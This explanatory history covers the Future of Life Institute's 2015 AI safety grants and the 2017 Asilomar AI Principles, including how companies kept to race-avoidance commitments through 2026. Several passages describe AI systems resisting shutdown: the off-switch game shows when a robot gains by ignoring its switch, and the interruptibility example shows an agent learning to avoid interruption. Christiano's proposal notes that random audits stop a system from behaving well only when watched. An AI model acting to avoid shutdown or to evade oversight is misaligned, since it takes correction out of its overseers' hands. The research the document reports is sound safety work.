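The same four researchers then used the idea on the off-switch problem from the research priorities document, which is that a capable system may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, they gave the robot uncertainty about whether its plan is good for the person. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −15. Here are its options:

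- If it goes ahead at once, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits and lets the person decide, the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so it expects 0.7 × 10 = 7.

The robot gains 4.5 by leaving the switch alone, without any added reward for obedience. But it gains nothing by waiting if it is certain about its plan. If the person chooses wrongly 40% of the time, the value of waiting falls to 2.4, and the robot does slightly better by ignoring the switch.

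Ryan Carey, who had attended MIRI workshops partly funded by FLI's grants, found another weakness in 2018. If the programmers misdescribe what the person might want, the robot may be confidently wrong and can lose its reason to obey. Solving the off-switch problem this way therefore requires giving the robot suitable doubts, which is still hard.

Russell centred his 2019 book *Human Compatible* on this idea. It remained hard to apply to large problems, because the robot has to reason about every goal the person might have. In 2025 Russell and a Berkeley team led by Cassidy Laidlaw reported progress with a program that helps people build houses in the video game *Minecraft*, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Meanwhile, most AI companies trained their systems by a simpler method that drew more on the work of another grant winner, Paul Christiano.

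### From a student grant to chatbots

Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he won $50,000. He wrote in his proposal that a person can't approve every decision a fast system makes, but a system that nobody checks might pursue the wrong goal. He suggested training the system to do what its operator would have done if the operator had been involved.

One way to do this is to send a small random sample of decisions to the operator. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and the operator reviews 100. If the operator disagrees with three of them, the system probably got about 300 wrong, and its developers can use the three corrections to improve it. Because the sample is random, the system can't predict which decisions will be checked and behave well only on those. Christiano acknowledged in his proposal that people would need help with decisions too complex for them to judge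 alone.

FLI's list of publications includes nothing by Christiano. In 2017, after joining OpenAI, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their method, a person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the first program uses the predictions as its reward. With about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method shares the main idea of the FLI proposal, since the program learns from a prediction of human judgement and people check only a small part of what it does.

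Long Ouyang, another winner, received about $100,000 to improve tools that write programs from a user's examples. In his project summary, he criticized these tools as "truthful rather than helpful". If a user wants a word that starts with the letter "a", such a tool might return just "a", which meets the requirement but is useless. Ouyang proposed using ideas from linguistics about how listeners guess what a speaker means.

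In 2022 Ouyang, by then at OpenAI, was first author of the paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with Christiano as a co-author. They trained a language model to follow instructions, using people's choices between answers. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Companies soon adopted the method widely.

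This is probably the largest practical effect of any idea that a 2015 winner worked on, but FLI's share in it is small and hard to establish. Christiano had been thinking about oversight before he applied, and OpenAI provided the staff and computers. FLI can fairly claim to have chosen two young researchers who later did important work on the problem they described in their applications.

### Unfamiliar situations

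Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, won $200,000 to study what he called "unknown unknowns". Most programs that recognise objects learn from a fixed list of categories. If a self-driving car's program has been trained on a thousand kinds of objects and the car encounters something else, the program will still label it as one of the thousand.

In the first year, Thomas Dietterich's team found that existing methods did badly on unfamiliar kinds of objects (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*). The team tested conformal prediction, in which a program gives a set of possible labels that should include the right one a chosen percentage of the time. The method worked very well on familiar kinds of objects. But the more training data one popular algorithm had, the more certain it became that new kinds belonged to a familiar category. A neural network trained on ordinary photographs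 did much the same with icons from the computer game *NetHack*.

The team instead gave each object a score for strangeness and raised an alarm when the score was too high. They compared several algorithms and found that the best was the isolation forest, which repeatedly cuts the data at random places. A strange example tends to end up alone after only a few cuts. Surprisingly, most of the algorithms needed only 500 to 2,000 examples to do well, and then got worse with more. In 2016 the team published a theory of the fast improvement, but they were still trying to explain the decline.

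The harder problem was deciding how unfamiliar an object must look before the program raises an alarm. The team wanted to catch 99% of unfamiliar objects without having examples of them. It presented a solution at the machine learning conference ICML in 2018. The program needs labelled examples of familiar objects, a large unlabelled sample from the real world, and an estimate of what fraction of that sample is unfamiliar.

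Suppose the sample has 10,000 objects and an estimated 10% are strange, which leaves 9,000 familiar ones. In the labelled examples, 80% of familiar objects score below a certain threshold, so about 7,200 of the familiar objects in the sample should too. If 7,210 objects in the sample score below it, the extra ten must be strange. With this threshold, the program misses those ten and catches the other 99% of the 1,000 strange objects. If the 10% estimate is too high, the program sets the threshold lower than it needs to and still catches at least 99%, but if the estimate is too low, that rate is no longer guaranteed.

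Dietterich called this a guarantee "with high probability", and it also assumes that the sample resembles what the system will encounter. It doesn't cover false alarms. In the example, 20% of familiar objects would set off the alarm, so a car that pulled over at every alarm would be useless.

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, became a leading researcher on this subject and founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Researchers now call the subject out-of-distribution detection, and it is a regular topic at machine learning conferences.

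Stefano Ermon of Stanford received $250,000 to work on a related problem, how to estimate probabilities quickly with a guaranteed limit on the error. A self-driving car, for example, has to estimate the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road. Exact calculations take too long when many things are uncertain, and fast approximations can be wrong by any amount.

His method turns the calculation into counting. Suppose a scene has 20 yes-or-no unknowns, which makes 1,048,576 possible combinations, all equally likely. To estimate how many are dangerous, meaning they end with the pedestrian in the road, the program adds random conditions one at a time. About half of all combinations satisfy each condition, which might be that an even number of certain unknowns are "yes". After adding each one, the program checks whether any dangerous combinations remain. If some usually remain after ten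 conditions but none usually remain after eleven, there are about 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, dangerous combinations, so the chance of the pedestrian being in the road is about 0.1%.

Conditions that involve many unknowns give strong guarantees but take a long time to check. In 2016, Ermon and his colleagues worked out how few unknowns the conditions can involve before the guarantees fail. The result advanced a subject he had worked on since his doctorate at Cornell, where Selman was one of his supervisors.

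GiveWell used the project as its example of work on calibrated uncertainty, which means that a system's confidence matches how often it is right. Ermon's guarantee covers the accuracy of the calculation but not of the model behind it, so if the car has a poor model of how pedestrians behave, the answer will still be wrong. Ermon later became better known for his work on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

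### Robots that explain themselves

Manuela Veloso, a former president of AAAI, ran several mobile robots, called CoBots, that did errands in the computer science buildings at Carnegie Mellon University. She won $200,000 to make such robots explain their choices. The Future of Life Institute lists two papers from 2016 on what her group called verbalization.

The robot logs its route, and the program turns the log into a description. The user can choose how much detail they want, so the same trip could become one sentence about how long it took or an account of each corridor and turn. Veloso's group also studied how people ask for more or less detail, and trained a program to recognise such requests.

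This worked because the CoBots' programmers had written down most of what the robots knew in readable forms such as maps and lists of places. A deep neural network's knowledge is instead spread over millions of numbers, and a fluent description of what the network did could be wrong about why. By the 2020s, interpretability researchers were mostly studying those numbers directly. Veloso left in 2018 to run AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase.

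### MIRI's theory

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won $250,000 to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. The proposal compared the work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who described a simple model of a multistage rocket in 1903, long before anyone could build one. MIRI wanted simple models of a system that accepts correction and of one that understands it is part of the world it acts on.

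One result was Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. Suppose an AI system can choose any action an ordinary person might take, and one in a million of these would be a disaster. A system that always picks the highest-scoring action might pick a disaster every time, if a flaw in the scoring favours it. A quantilizer picks at random from the best 1%, so its chance of picking a disaster is only 1 in 10,000 even if every disastrous action is in that group. The designer gives up some performance to limit the risk, and the limit depends on disasters being rare among ordinary people's actions.

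Scott Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers published logical induction in September 2016, a way for a program to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. They treated the probabilities as market prices and showed that no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a fixed amount. A program that uses the method can come to trust its own future judgement. This partly solves a problem raised by Gödel's theorem, which stops a program from proving that a successor with the same rules is reliable. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use.

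MIRI also used grant money for workshops, and it held a 22-day series of talks and workshops with FHI in 2016. More than 50 people from 25 institutions came, including Russell, Selman, Rossi and Dietterich. Most AI researchers had ignored MIRI in 2014, but two presidents of the field's main societies took part in the 2016 series.

The theory had little influence on how companies built AI. In 2024, MIRI made public communication and policy its main work and parted with its remaining theory team.

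### Human control of weapons

Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, received about $137,000 to study how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 had introduced the phrase, and diplomats were using it in talks at the United Nations in Geneva, but it had no agreed definition.

In April 2016 Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote a briefing paper for the talks. They argued that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, that its users need accurate information about the target and surroundings, that people must be able to act in time, and that someone must be accountable. A soldier who presses a button whenever a screen prompts him to is technically in control of the weapon, but his control doesn't meet these conditions if he can't tell what the system has detected.

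The paper doesn't settle how much information is enough or how quickly a person must be able to step in, and governments still disagree about this. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, but governments had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025. The idea that people should keep some control has wide support, but the phrase was in use before the grant, and many campaigners and diplomats worked on it.

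### The Oxford and Cambridge centre

Nick Bostrom applied for the $1.5 million award that FHI and CSER shared, which was meant to fund a Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. If the money lasted three years, it came to about $500,000 a year for centers at two universities.

Bostrom and his colleagues wanted to design policies for superintelligence before anyone could build it. Their proposal said that governments had often made policy for powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, only after people had started to use them. The centre would "formulate, analyze, and test" policies for governments and companies. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* quotes Bostrom on two sources of danger, irresponsible governments and the "unprecedented capability" of the technology.

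It held two workshops in its first year. One, in Oxford, was on controlling advanced AI, and ranged from technical questions to whether countries could develop it jointly, as they had built the International Space Station. The other was on policy, and in some sessions participants looked for weaknesses in their own plans. Open Philanthropy helped with a session on what funders could do about existential risk.

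Bostrom also wrote a paper on whether AI developers should publish their work openly. He thought openness was mostly good in the short term. In the long term, he argued, it could leave several competitors close together as they approached superintelligence, so none of them could slow down for safety without falling behind.

Armstrong worked with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which approaches the off-switch differently from Russell's group. Suppose a robot earns 10 points a day for working outdoors and 6 for working indoors, but people bring it inside on half of the outdoor days because of rain, and it earns nothing on those days. Outdoor work then averages 5 points, so a simple learning program learns to avoid interruption by staying indoors.

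Armstrong and Orseau showed that some standard learning methods don't have this fault. In Q-learning, for instance, the program judges an action by the best it could do next, whatever actually happens, so it can go on valuing outdoor work at 10 points. They also found a way to change Sarsa, a similar method that does have the fault. Their approach doesn't require the robot to understand what people want, so it avoids Russell's problem of giving the robot suitable doubts. But the results cover learning programs that can try everything many times, and don't show what a system would do if it could plan ways to disable its switch.

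The list on FLI's site includes both papers but doesn't show which grant funded each one. The centre's grant probably funded them, although FHI had other funders.

The centre didn't last under its own name. Allan Dafoe, one of the 2018 winners, continued FHI's policy work, and his group left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million from another charity and soon overshadowed the joint project.

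### How much did the grants add?

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) repeats FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. Both numbers are too high. FLI's list has 43 publications, presumably the source of the first number, but eight are listed as technical reports or working papers, or without any journal or conference. One of the eight dates from 2013, before FLI existed. At least one of the others did appear at a conference, so the true number of peer-reviewed papers for the first year was probably about 36.

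The 87 workshops include events where a grant winner only spoke. Peter Asaro, who won a grant to study legal liability for AI, gave talks at blockchain workshops in Hong Kong and Sydney, and FLI lists both. FLI names 16 workshops that the grants helped pay for, counting six by MIRI separately. It doesn't appear to have counted doctoral theses.

Three of the papers from the first year appeared at NIPS. Russell and two colleagues taught a graduate course at Berkeley on "Human-Compatible AI". The grant winners were due to report on their progress at FLI's next conference, in January 2017.

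A paper's acknowledgements show who paid for it, but not whether the researchers would have done the work anyway. In three cases, FLI paid for research close to what the researchers were already doing. Ermon had been publishing on his counting method for years. Dietterich's team had already drafted a journal article comparing algorithms for detecting anomalies, and rebuilt its tests partly because of reviewers' comments on that draft. Russell was promoting inverse reinforcement learning before Musk promised any money.

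An established professor with other funding could use a grant of $200,000 over three years to add a student or to continue the group's existing work. Dietterich said in Kumar's announcement that the grant would "launch" his work on unknown unknowns, and the 2018 result suggests that it did move him in a new direction.

Open Philanthropy assessed the projects in 2017 but did not name most of them. It thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition. It suspected that at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy, and some of the eight that went to the effective altruism movement, would have gone ahead anyway. It expected two more grants to be valuable, one for training AI students in careful reasoning and one for a summer school for gifted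 teenagers. It said it had little confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth.

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects, so Open Philanthropy did not comment specifically on at least eight. Its estimate seems to mean that between a quarter and a third of the projects were both promising and due to the competition. It looked more closely at the eight projects that had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. After a year, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than it expected.

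About 14 of the 32 project grants have no paper on FLI's list. The list covers only a selection from the first year, so some of the 14 published later or elsewhere. It omits Roff's briefing paper, for example. One Stanford project promised software that comes with a proof that its mathematics is correct, and a Stanford student, Daniel Selsam, published a system of that kind in 2017.

Some other grants have no papers on FLI's list. One gave Selman about $25,000 to study whether computational complexity, the theory of how much computing a problem needs, would limit an intelligence explosion. The project might have tested one of his main disagreements with Bostrom. Two other grants without listed papers funded a study of AI systems with motives modelled on the human brain and a one-year project on using AI agents to police other AI agents.

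## How were the 23 Asilomar AI Principles written, and did anyone follow them?

In January 2017 FLI brought about 150 people to the Asilomar conference centre in California and asked them to vote on statements about how people should develop AI. It kept the 23 statements that had at least 90% support and published them as the Asilomar AI Principles. Thousands of people signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018. FLI set no penalties for breaking them and appointed nobody to check whether signatories followed them. In 2025 and 2026, the AI companies whose leaders had been at Asilomar only partly followed the principles on racing and self-improving systems.

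### The meeting

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) sets out the programme, which began with a two-day workshop on 4 and 5 January for the winners of the 2015 grants. They presented their work in groups, starting with value learning, and then debated it with guests. One panel argued over whether self-improving AI would take off quickly, slowly or never. On another, a "red team" including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI discussed what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence.

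The main conference ran from that evening until lunchtime on Sunday 8 January. It covered the same subjects as the Puerto Rico conference two years earlier: economics on Friday, human-level AI and superintelligence on Saturday, and law, policy and ethics on Sunday. FLI listed 156 attendees, compared with 84 in Puerto Rico. Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio came this time, along with Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, two well-known doubters about superintelligence, and all four gave talks or sat on panels. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also attended. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who had paid for much of FLI's earlier work.

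FLI again promised confidentiality and posted talks only with the speaker's approval. The fullest account by a guest is *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex. The blogger, who said he had never written a program longer than "hello world", followed the confidentiality policy and named few speakers.

The organizers chose Asilomar as a deliberate reference to the 1975 meeting there on recombinant DNA, as had the organizers of the 2009 AAAI panel. In 1974 leading biologists had asked their colleagues to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments. At Asilomar the next year they agreed which experiments could resume, what containment each needed, and which were still too dangerous. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines that laboratories it funded had to follow.

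The main difference between the two meetings is that the AI researchers of 2017 had not stopped any experiments, and their principles do not name any. A biologist in 1976 could look up an experiment and find out what kind of laboratory it required, but someone planning to train a large AI system in 2017 could not learn from the 23 principles whether to go ahead.

One reader of Slate Star Codex thought the difference favored the 2017 meeting, because the 1975 bans had covered experiments that are now routine and had only delayed progress. Another quoted the biologist Sydney Brenner, who mocked the 1975 guidelines for judging DNA by how dangerous its source was. By that logic, Brenner wrote, DNA from a lion would need stricter containment than DNA from a pet cat. A third reader replied that caution had been sensible in 1975, when biologists knew far less about what genes did. Some of the 1975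 rules did turn out to be wrong, a risk that FLI's principles mostly avoid because they are so general that they rule out little.

### From a long list to 23 principles

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first read reports on the benefits and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it. They then condensed the overlapping opinions into a shorter list of principles.

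Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended, compared this stage to a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that Stanford, the engineering society IEEE and the White House had each published their own principles, and that FLI had done something more useful by consolidating them.

Before the conference, the organisers surveyed the people they had invited about a draft list of principles. The invitees suggested changes and additions, and the organisers revised the list substantially. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new version and wrote detailed comments. They added several principles, reworded others, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed everyone at the conference on each version of each principle, and kept only those with at least 90%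 support.

The discussions varied widely from table to table. The Slate Star Codex blogger thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them. At the blogger's table, a Harvard philosophy professor explained the moral reasoning behind each draft and led the group to what seemed the obvious answer. The blogger's girlfriend told him that people at other tables nearly came to blows. Some of his friends rolled their eyes at the exercise, and others became very emotional. The programme had two two-hour breakout sessions and a lunch session for the principles, so the groups had a few hours at most.

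### What 90% of the guests shows

FLI did not publish the vote on each principle, so 90% is only a minimum. It is also a figure for each principle separately. Suppose all 156 people voted. Up to 15 could have rejected any one principle without removing it, and a different 15 could have rejected the next. If each voter had a 90% chance of accepting each principle, independently of the others, the chance of accepting all 23 would be

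0.9²³ ≈ 0.09

so only about one voter in eleven would have agreed with the whole list. If the same 15 people had rejected everything, 90% would have agreed with all of it. The true share was probably between these figures, because someone who disliked one principle about superintelligence probably disliked others, and some principles may have had nearly unanimous support.

FLI chose the voters, so the vote did not measure opinion in the field. The programme lists 25 grant winners who gave talks, so about a sixth of the guests were there to report on work that FLI had paid for. Nine more were FLI's local organisers. The organisers also wrote the list that the groups started from. Even so, the guests included people who disagreed strongly about the dangers of AI, such as Yudkowsky and Etzioni, and a principle failed if more than a tenth of the guests objected. The threshold therefore favoured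 wording that people could accept for different reasons.

In their accounts, FLI, Lin and the blogger don't name any idea that the threshold removed, so readers can't tell whether a missing idea had 85% support or was never suggested. The final text gives some hints about where agreement ended. FLI had called for a ban on autonomous weapons in its 2015 letter, but the principle on the subject is only that people should avoid an arms race in them. There is no proposal among the 23 to slow AI research, license developers or let outsiders inspect their work. The drafters wrote a disagreement into at least one principle, with the words "There being no consensus".

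### The three groups

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives the full text, with five principles under "Research Issues", thirteen under "Ethics and Values" and five under "Longer-term Issues".

Under the research principles, AI research should aim for "beneficial intelligence", and funders of AI should also fund research on making it beneficial, including how to keep systems from malfunctioning and what legal status they should have. The fifth principle, Race Avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It depended on safety standards, but none had been agreed for AI in 2017.

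The ethical principles cover more ordinary ground, such as privacy, broadly shared prosperity, and the ability to find out why a system caused harm. Under the most demanding one, Value Alignment, designers of highly autonomous systems should make sure that the systems' goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". A clean record in testing would not be enough, for the reason Bostrom had given in 2014. Nobody knew how to give such an assurance for a complex learning system, as the 2015 research priorities document had made clear. Francesca Rossi, by then at IBM, thought the principle was too narrow and wanted it to include systems that only advise the person making the final decision.

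Lin worried about which values the designers would use. "At Asilomar, there was a lot of talk about aligning AI with human values", he told Gizmodo, but little discussion of what those values were. He thought technologists were uncomfortable with that question. A system that perfectly follows its owner's values is a terrible weapon if those values are bad.

The longer-term principles deal with AI far more advanced than that of 2017. Under the Recursive Self-Improvement principle, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could make them rapidly better or more numerous "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The principle addresses the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and it allows people to build such systems if the controls are strict.

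Under the Common Good principle, superintelligence has to serve widely shared ethical ideals and should benefit everyone "rather than one state or organization". The principle came from Bostrom, who had proposed a "Common Good Principle" in his book and at Puerto Rico. The guests at Asilomar approved nearly the same wording. Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious of the 23, because people would first have to agree on a set of ethical values.

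Lin also saw a problem with the principle that people should plan for catastrophic risks to an extent "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact usually means the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm. He imagined a risk to everyone alive with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. With a population of 7.5 billion, the expected loss is 75 lives, the same as for an accident that is certain to kill 75 people. If planners also count ten trillion people who might live in the future, the expected loss rises to 100,000 lives, though the probability is unchanged. The result depends almost entirely on whom planners count, which the principle does not specify.

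### Weld, Yampolskiy and Capability Caution

The clearest published dispute was over the Capability Caution principle: "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Daniel Weld, a University of Washington professor who had signed the 2015 open letter, told FLI that he agreed with it, since scientists shouldn't make strong assumptions about anything without evidence. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger.

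Weld thought this was a distraction from larger and nearer problems. He was much more worried about people losing their jobs and needing health care, education and a basic income. He also worried more about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than about a system deciding on its own to do it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended the principle by comparing AI safety with cryptography. Cryptographers normally assume the worst case, such as an attacker who knows exactly how the code works. Yampolskiy wanted AI safety researchers to assume that AI will become as capable as possible. If that turns out to be wrong, he argued, people will be overprepared but fine.

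Yampolskiy's defence goes further than the principle does. Refusing to assume that AI has a limit, a position Weld accepted, doesn't require assuming that it has none. The comparison with codes also ignores the resources that preparation requires. A code designer who expects a stronger attacker can often use a longer key, which takes little extra computation. Preparing for superintelligence takes researchers and money, and the results would do little for a lorry driver who has lost his job. Yampolskiy's argument works well while preparation uses few resources, as it did in 2017, when few people did such research. It would be weaker if the subject took a large share of the money and attention that Weld wanted for more immediate problems.

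### Signatures and official support

The principles had more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). Gizmodo soon reported nearly 2,300, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers. The total eventually reached 5,720. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) gives 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, so researchers made up a little under a third.

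Anyone could sign the principles on FLI's website, as with the 2015 open letter, which has about twice as many signatures. The famous signatories mattered more than the total number. FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, Tom Gruber of Apple, Bengio, Musk and Hawking. It also claims the support of research leaders at Facebook and OpenAI.

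Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, cited some of those companies when he introduced a resolution in April 2018 to endorse the principles. "The heads of AI at Facebook and Google and Apple are signatories", he told Techwire. He expected advances in AI to fundamentally change almost every area of policy, and thought the legislature had so far considered the subject only narrowly.

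The resolution, ACR 215, had 73 sponsors, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018). It passed the Assembly on 25 June and passed the Senate unanimously on 30 August. The hearings listed in CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) lasted 62 minutes in total, with half of that time in the Senate's judiciary committee. A concurrent resolution of this kind expresses the legislature's opinion and creates no legal duties. FLI called it "legislation" and "historic" in its announcement, but admitted that the principles set no enforceable rules.

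Legislators tried to repeat the endorsement in 2023 with a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96. In its analysis, the California Assembly committee called six years "several lifetimes" in technology but judged the principles as relevant as ever. One reason is that they contained little that could go out of date. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to none, and the Senate sent it to a committee. The history in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) ends there. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024, but that was the last day of the two-year session, when unfinished business lapses, so it probably died in committee.

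### How they compare with later lists

FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* calls the principles "formative" to many later efforts in AI ethics and governance. They were certainly early. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations, and 88% of them dated from after 2016. No theme appeared in all 84. The table compares the five most common themes with what the guests at Asilomar approved.

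| Theme | Documents out of 84 | In the Asilomar AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explaining failures and court decisions, openness among researchers |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Sharing benefits and prosperity, but nothing on biased systems |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Safety, catastrophic risks, weapons |
| Responsibility | 60 | Designers share moral responsibility for how people use AI |
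| Privacy | 47 | Control over one's own data, no unreasonable loss of liberty |

The gap on bias is surprising because the conference covered biased algorithms. By 2019 they were central to most discussions of AI ethics. The list is also unusual for including longer-term principles, since most later guidelines were about systems already in use.

*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, 2019) compared the Asilomar list with five others. It sorted 47 principles under four headings from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth for explaining how systems work and who is accountable. The section on avoiding harm has "Capability Caution" in its title and cites FLI's principles on arms races and self-improvement. The European Commission's expert group on AI drew on this framework for its 2019 ethics guidelines.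 FLI's list therefore had some influence on European policy, though only as one of six sources.

A group of Chinese universities, companies and institutes raised similar concerns in the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which called for cooperation to avoid a malicious AI race and for continued research on the risks of superintelligence. In April 2026, a conference on AI in nuclear and biological security produced its own "Asilomar Principles", unrelated to FLI's list. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, explain that the conference's secretariat adopted them based on discussions among more than 100 experts. The secretariat did not claim that 90% of the experts had agreed.

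### The critics

A common complaint was that the principles were not binding. Gizmodo pointed out that developers could violate them without consequences, and that FLI had made no provision for updating them. Mind Matters' *Asilomar AI Principles* (2021), an opinion piece, dismissed them as "a few vague ethical aspirations" offered to guide a "top-down control regime", though aspirations that vague cannot control much.

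Aguirre, who had helped to organise the conference, told Gizmodo that vagueness was useful at that stage and that he hoped people would interpret the goal of beneficial intelligence in many ways. He wanted developers to think about the effects of their tools as well as making them stronger and faster. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) says the organisers hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion" and goals to aim at.

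Lin made the stronger case, arguing that norms change behaviour even without laws. His example was the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the United States never signed. He argued that the country followed it anyway because breaking such a strong norm would be politically damaging. The norm had some effect for years, but in November 2024, when the war in Ukraine had made the mines useful, the US government approved sending them there.

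An experiment on programmers also counts against him. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers eleven situations that called for an ethical decision. They reminded some participants of the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. The reminder had no detectable effect on the answers. Reading a code for a few minutes is a weak test of how a norm affects people over years, but most signatories of the Asilomar list probably did little more than read it.

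Lin did not expect much of norms on their own either. He told Conn that if they were the main defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride". Doctors and lawyers have licences that a professional body can revoke, while anyone who can write code can work on AI. He doubted that people from such different fields could form a profession able to enforce a code of conduct.

The second complaint was about who had written the list. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised it within weeks of the conference. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the principles on transparency were too narrow. He wanted the public to know what advanced AI systems were for and how they worked. Otherwise people would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and to settle their ambiguities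 fairly. For instance, one principle requires that powerful AI respect the processes on which "the health of society" depends, and people disagree about what a healthy society is. Hibbard thought history had many examples where trusting such elites had been a mistake.

The guest list supports part of this complaint. Most guests were American or European. The Slate Star Codex blogger noticed this when discussion turned to arms races and the guests realised they lacked good contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. He asked any such researchers who read his blog to write to him. CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, praised the principles but said he looked forward to more partners from around the world. FLI invited lawyers, economists and human rights campaigners as well as technologists. It also widened the audience by translating the principles into languages including Chinese and Russian,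 but only after the guests had settled the text.

### Race Avoidance in 2025 and 2026

Race Avoidance is hard to follow because each company has a reason to break it. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to test a new system for six months or for one. If both test for six months, each earns 6. If only one hurries, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. If both hurry, each earns 3. Each company earns more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and earn 3 instead of 6. Lin's norms could change this if breaking them did enough damage to a company's reputation. If that damage were worth 3, a company would earn 5 by hurrying alone and nothing if both hurried, so each would do better by testing for six months.

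At least one company made a similar promise soon after Asilomar. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage before artificial general intelligence could become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a careful project came close to building such a system first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

The record for 2025 is mostly poor. In March, Google released its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but didn't publish the accompanying safety document until about three weeks later. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to check new models, down from months. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change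 and make sure the overall risk didn't rise much. The rule is still close to the opposite of the Race Avoidance principle, since it allows OpenAI to cut corners because a competitor has.

OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, also cooperated in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. This is a good example of following the principle, though the models were already on the market, so neither company had to delay a release.

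Anthropic did not exist in 2017, but Amodei sat on panels at Asilomar. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The reasoning is the same as in the example of the two companies, since a careful company that stops alone may fall behind.

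Several Asilomar guests disagreed in 2023 about whether to pause together. Musk and Bengio signed FLI's letter asking for a pause. *williamkiely's shortform* quotes a book saying that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei refused, and that Hassabis objected "fiercely". Hassabis, Musk and Bengio had all signed the Asilomar AI Principles, and all three could claim to be keeping to them.

By September 2026 Amodei was himself arguing for slower AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. The news agency ANI (2026) reported that Altman agreed and would make the same commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, formerly Facebook, implied that an industry-wide slowdown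 wasn't necessary.

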